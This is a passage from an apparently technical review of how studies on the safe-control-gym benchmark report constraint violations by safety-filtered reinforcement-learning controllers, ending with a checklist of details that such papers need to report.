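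At a push of 8, Yin and colleagues list the model-based filter's result as "fail" because its solver found no solution. They are right to show this, but it makes averages misleading. In the stabilisation task, the filter has 0.00% violations at the three lower noise levels and "fail" at the highest, so averaging only the available numbers would give it a violation rate of zero.

The correction sum is also hard to compare with other papers because its definition doesn't specify whether it covers one episode or all 100. The figure of 189 implies a typical correction of about 0.8 if it covers one episode, or 0.08 if it covers all 100. Dividing by the number of steps would remove the ambiguity.

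#### A 2026 study on safe-control-gym

*Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* reports violation rates from 10 test episodes at the end of training for each of three seeds. On cart-pole stabilisation, the violation rate was 0% for SAC with the filter and 23% for plain SAC, while their returns were almost equal (88.6 and 88.5). With no violations in 30 episodes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the filtered violation rate is 9.5% per episode.

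Counting negative barrier values can give a different total from counting constraint violations. The quadrotor's constraint is a minimum height, but its barrier is a weighted sum of height above that minimum and vertical velocity. With both weights set to 1, a drone 20 cm above the minimum and sinking at 0.3 m/s has $h = -0.1$, so it would count as a violation even though it satisfies the constraint. A drone 10 cm below the minimum and climbing at 0.3 m/s has $h = 0.2$, so its violation would be missed. If the quadrotor rates use this barrier, they can't be compared with rates from the suite's own constraint check.

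The cart-pole results don't seem to match the stated position limit of ±0.2 m. The two barriers are the cart's distances to either end of that range, so neither can exceed 0.4 m while the cart is inside it, but the reported minimum is about 1.94. A limit of 2 m would fit that value much better. The table also lists a cost of 9.6 for both methods, even though only one violated the constraint. The cost may measure something else, or the columns may use different limits. The zero may be correct, but a reader can't tell which limit it refers to.

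On cart-pole tracking, the filter corrected only about 0.02% of steps by the end of training. The study concludes that the policy has internalised the constraint, which is plausible, but it reports no filter-off run to confirm this.

| Study | Violation figure | Data behind it | Other safety figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Fraction of time | Curves over training on the cart-pole | – |
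| Gronauer and colleagues | Total over training | Five seeds; violations end the episode | Share of steps without a plan |
| Oh and colleagues | Total up to a common budget | Five seeds; 100,000 or 150,000 training steps | – |
| Yin and colleagues | Share of steps | 100 test episodes per condition | Sum of squared corrections |
| *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* | Share of steps with a negative barrier | 10 test episodes for each of three seeds | Share of steps corrected, share with slack, lowest barrier value |

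No formula converts one of these figures into another. A total can be converted to a share only if the paper also gives the number of steps, and the number of episodes behind a share of steps can't be worked out from the share alone. Comparing a new result with an old one usually requires rerunning the old method or saving enough of the new run's log to compute the older paper's measure as well.

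### What to report

A violation figure from safe-control-gym is much easier to check if the paper gives the following:

- The commit hash as well as the release name. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of safe-control-gym* lists five releases, two of which have the title "Annual Reviews", and the branches that Yuan and colleagues name in a copy of the README can change over time.
- The constraint file, with the limits written out. Otherwise nobody can tell which boundary a count of zero refers to.
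- All tolerances, with their units. A few centimetres can decide whether a policy that flies along a limit violates it constantly or never.
- Slack penalties, and how often the slack was positive. A filter with slack may permit a violation on purpose, so the reader needs to know how cheap that was.
- Filter settings, meaning the horizon or decay rate, the safety margins and the terminal set or barrier. They determine how many harmless actions the filter corrects.
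- Solver failures, and the action that followed them. On those steps the filter certified nothing new. Gronauer and colleagues found no plan on up to 2% of steps in most tasks, but on about 39% in the worst case with a two-jointed arm.
- Starting states, including any that the authors rejected. Keeping only certifiable states removes the episodes in which a violation was unavoidable.
- The number of training seeds, separately from the number of test episodes. More flights of the same policy don't show how much training results vary.
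- Results from both the filter-on and the filter-off run, from the same starting states. The filter-on count alone can't separate a safe policy from a busy filter.
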